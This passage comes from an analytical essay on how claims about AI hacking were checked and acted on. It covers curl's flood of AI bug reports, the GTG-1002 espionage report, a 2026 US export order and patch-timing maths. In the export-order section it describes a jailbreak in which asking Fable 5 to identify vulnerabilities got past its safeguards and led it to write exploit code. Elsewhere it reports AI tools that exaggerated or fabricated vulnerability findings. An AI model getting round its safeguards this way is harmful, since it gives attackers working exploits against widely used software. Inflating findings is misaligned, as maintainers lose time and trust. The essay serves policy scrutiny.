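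The argument relies on Binance's account, and Binance has an interest in how people explain the loss. Segal's conclusion that the remaining steps needed no AI is reasonable for sham interviews, because criminals ran them before language models existed. But the thieves may also have used AI in ways that left no trace in Binance's records.

### How quickly outsiders could check

Critics had responded quickly to some of the earlier claims too. The larger change is in what they had to work with.

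| Claim | First outside check | What the checkers had |
|---|---|---|
| PassGAN, 2017 | Within weeks | The paper, but no code |
| GPT-4 and the 87%, 2024 | The same month | The paper, but no agent code or records of runs |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Two days | A few published flaws |
| Lattice attack, November 2026 | The same day | The full results, two weeks in advance |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026 | No public check by 5 December | Nothing public |

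No one compared PassGAN with other tools on equal terms until 2025. CIRG, by contrast, could publish on the first day because Anthropic had given it the material early. But this also meant Anthropic chose who saw the results first, so the panel was initially less independent than critics who worked without a company's help. This matters less for the lattice papers than it would for a secret result, because anyone can now check the proofs.

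Zero Energy's advantage was that its headline result came from a test run by a government institute rather than by the company that sells the model. But no other group has repeated the test, and the institute's setup error shows why a second one would be useful. Segal checked the Binance case within weeks, but this check was the least independent of the three because it relied on the victim's description of the attack.

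## How exaggeration and dismissal affected decisions about risk

Many people had to act on claims about AI hacking before anyone could check them. The most detailed record of the resulting harm comes from Daniel Stenberg, who regularly publishes figures as lead developer of curl, the data-transfer program in which Mythos found one minor flaw. Governments explained much less about their decisions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models without publishing the order or the reasons for it.

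### curl's false reports, and then its real ones

curl began paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities in 2019. By July 2025 the programme had brought in 81 real ones and paid out more than $90,000. But Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, and that about 20% were "AI slop", false reports written by AI. Each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour, and sometimes as long as three hours. At a rate of 5%, the security team had to read 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, which took roughly

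20 reports × 3 people × 0.5 hours = 30 hours.

Some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. Stenberg attributed about six of the 30 hours to AI slop, though he suspected AI in many of the other bad reports. In later slides, he put the share of slop at 30–70% and said the exact rate was hard to assess.

Stenberg blamed marketing that had convinced people AI could do this work. But he was inferring the reporters' motives, and the rewards alone were a reason to try. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts. The project ended the rewards at the start of February 2026.

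Within weeks, the reports improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, although almost all of them involved AI. People from 27 other projects told him they had seen the same trend, which ending the rewards can't explain, though it may have put off careless reporters. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer whom Willison (2026) quotes, had found the earlier AI reports "kind of funny" but said, "Now we have real reports." Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with Stenberg, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

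The real reports made more work than the false ones had. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* of an "avalanche" of high-priority work. curl was receiving more than one report a day, up from about two a week in the first half of 2025. Each report takes at least one and a half hours, so the minimum workload had risen from about three hours a week to more than ten. Each confirmed vulnerability also needs a fix and a public notice. Stenberg wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

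curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and no emergency arose. It was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The flood of saved-up reports that the team feared did not come either. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week back, one of them a real vulnerability.

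Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use them, but he hopes more people will help with the work. He says the change was made because of the number of reports. Most of these are now accurate, so exaggeration had little to do with the decision.

AI tools still exaggerate how serious their findings are. In November, a free Anthropic scanning service reported 45 "security vulnerabilities" to the curl project. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the rejected reports proposed a change that would have created the flaw it described. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed.

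Some people urged Stenberg to ignore all AI-written reports. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the reward programme had produced in its first six years, and every recent report had involved AI. Ignoring such reports would have left many of those flaws in a program with billions of installations.

### A senator's response to the espionage report

Anthropic published its report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded on social media that "this is going to destroy us" unless AI regulation became a priority, Common Dreams reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules to suit themselves. LeCun also accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models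 "regulated out of existence", according to The Stack.

Murphy had already called for AI regulation before the report, arguing in a June article that the US needed it to compete with China, according to Axios (2025). The accusation of regulatory capture also predated the report. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* mentions a similar one by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, shows that Sacks made it on 14 October, a month before the report. The public record therefore shows that politicians used the report to support what they already believed, but not that it changed any policy.

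Murphy's prediction went far beyond what a campaign with a handful of successful intrusions could support. LeCun's reply was about Anthropic's motives, which don't show whether the attack happened. Similar operations reported in 2026 suggest that "dubious" was the wrong word for the main finding.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards meant to block hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable or Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

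According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that an export needs a licence. It had used this power fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At first it was unclear whose. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency, while SiliconANGLE (2026) described two possible sources:

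- Britain's AI Security Institute had announced "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would work for almost any request. After two more days of work, its method sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack.
- Amazon had reported a jailbreak to the government.

Amazon's report is the better-supported explanation for the order. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic later said that the order followed a government review of the report. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to identify vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code to demonstrate one.

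Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. It was fair to ask for a comparison with other models, but a jailbreak demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, so the demonstration gives only a lower limit on the risk. To settle the question, the government would have needed to try the technique on difficult targets and compare the results with those of other public models.

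None of this shows that hype caused the order. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in April may have made officials more likely to treat a jailbreak as an emergency, but that is an inference. Just Security mentions the suspicion that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

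Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organised against the order. Dozens of them warned that the order could weaken American defences. Security teams also use the demonstration code at issue to understand flaws and test repairs, and laboratories that feared punishment might completely remove their models' ability to write it.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, so the department wasn't necessarily admitting that the concern had been baseless. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its caution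 extended beyond Anthropic.

British authorities published more of their evidence, including the AI Security Institute's test results. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the American policy institute IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that AI hacking abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

### Why it matters which ability people misjudge

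People who overrate AI's ability to discover flaws have a reason to spend more on auditing code. Audits help the software's maker, but protect users only after the maker has written a patch and users have installed it. Attackers can also learn from the patch where the flaw was. People who underrate AI's ability to develop exploits may think they have weeks to install the patch.

IAPS, citing the website Zero Day Clock, reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The last figure is probably too low if the site groups flaws by disclosure date, because flaws disclosed that month but exploited later would not have been counted yet. The data also leave out flaws that nobody exploited. IAPS thinks AI has probably contributed to the fall, but the averages can't show how much.

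Even so, the two recent figures show what is at stake. Suppose an organisation installs all available repairs every T days, repairs appear at random times, and attackers have a working exploit d days after each repair appears. If d is smaller than T, the average time for which attackers can use a flaw is

(T − d)² ÷ 2T days.

| Time between updates | Average exposure if the exploit takes 23 days | Average exposure if it takes 20 hours |
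|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 2.7 days |
| 30 days | 0.8 days | 14 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 44 days |

Monthly updates would have been almost enough against the slower attackers, but they leave a flaw open to the faster ones for two weeks on average. A code audit does not shorten that time, and it may add to the number of fixes waiting to be installed.

Slow patching can have causes other than complacency. In a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, cited by IAPS, only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared interrupting operations. Convincing these organisations that AI can write exploits would not give them more staff. It is also hard to show that disbelief in AI's hacking ability led to a particular breach, because this would require internal records that victims rarely publish.

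Keeping a flaw secret while developers fix it also gives less protection than it used to. Linus Torvalds, the head of the Linux project, told people who find bugs with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too" (GamingOnLinux, 2026). If two well-meaning researchers can find the same flaw independently, an attacker probably can as well.

Soon after the Mythos announcement, CSIS argued that AI was not producing zero-day exploits at scale and told policymakers not to plan around "speculative worst-case scenarios". This was out of date within months, when Anthropic reported attackers using AI to search for new flaws. But the dismissal was unlikely to do much harm, because CSIS had also recommended faster patching, better protection of logins, and dividing networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. An organisation that followed this advice would have been better prepared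 for the attacks CSIS thought unlikely.

### Who gains from each kind of error

AI laboratories can gain from making their models sound either dangerous or ordinary. In April, Anthropic promoted Mythos as better than almost all human experts at finding flaws. In June, when there was an order against it, the company stressed that what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done was nothing special. Both statements may be true, since they concern different results, but each suited the company at the time.

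Critics also disagree about what the laboratories want. According to Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions. The campaign group Public Citizen accuses AI companies of warning about danger while paying lobbyists to weaken the rules. Both could be right, because a company can support one rule and fight another.

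Security vendors can use alarming numbers as advertising. The password-cracking figures from Home Security Heroes and the withdrawn ransomware paper both came wholly or partly from companies that stood to profit from alarm, but it is not publicly known whether the figures led to any sales. Vendors also gain from playing down someone else's product, as AISLE did with Mythos.

A few days after the Mythos announcement, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, called the model "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth" in a video. He later withdrew the line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He had reasoned that Mythos seemed to match the best state hacking groups, which can break into almost anything. But Anthropic had not shown that the model could combine enough flaws to take over fully updated computers, and iPhones are especially hard to break into.

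Sceptics win attention with witty remarks. The Stack quotes a well-known researcher, The Grugq, who asked why Chinese attackers had to use Anthropic's model if China was doing so well in AI. The remark is funny but is not evidence of whether the attack took place. LeCun also had a direct interest, because stricter rules could have affected the models Meta had released openly.

### Warning early on weak evidence

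The best argument for early warning is that preparation takes longer than an attack. Anthropic couldn't publish most of the flaws Mythos had found until developers had repaired them, so anyone who waited for full proof would have lost the time the warning was meant to provide. Nor does a warning need to be probably true to be worth acting on. Suppose faster patching costs a company $200,000 and would prevent a loss of $5 million if the threat is real. The expense is justified if the chance that the threat is real exceeds

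$200,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 4%.

Wiblin adds that the size of Mythos's lead over other models hardly matters for this decision. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, the ability was spreading faster than people thought, which is a reason to prepare sooner.

The best argument against early warning is that the calculation used to justify it can justify almost anything if someone imagines a large enough loss. That calculation also ignores how false alarms make people less likely to trust later warnings. In 2024, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have made up both the bug and the fix. In 2025, The Stack cited this episode as a reason to distrust the GTG-1002 report, which was probably accurate.

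Companies also have limited staff and money for responding to warnings. CSIS notes that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and that many attackers log in with stolen or leaked passwords. A company that spends its budget preparing for AI-written zero-day exploits may remain vulnerable to these simpler attacks.

The strength of evidence a warning needs therefore depends on the action it is used to justify. Faster patching is useful even if the AI threat turns out to be smaller than expected, so weak evidence is enough to recommend it. The June order took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers for more than two weeks. A measure like that needs much better evidence, including a comparison with the models that stayed on the market.
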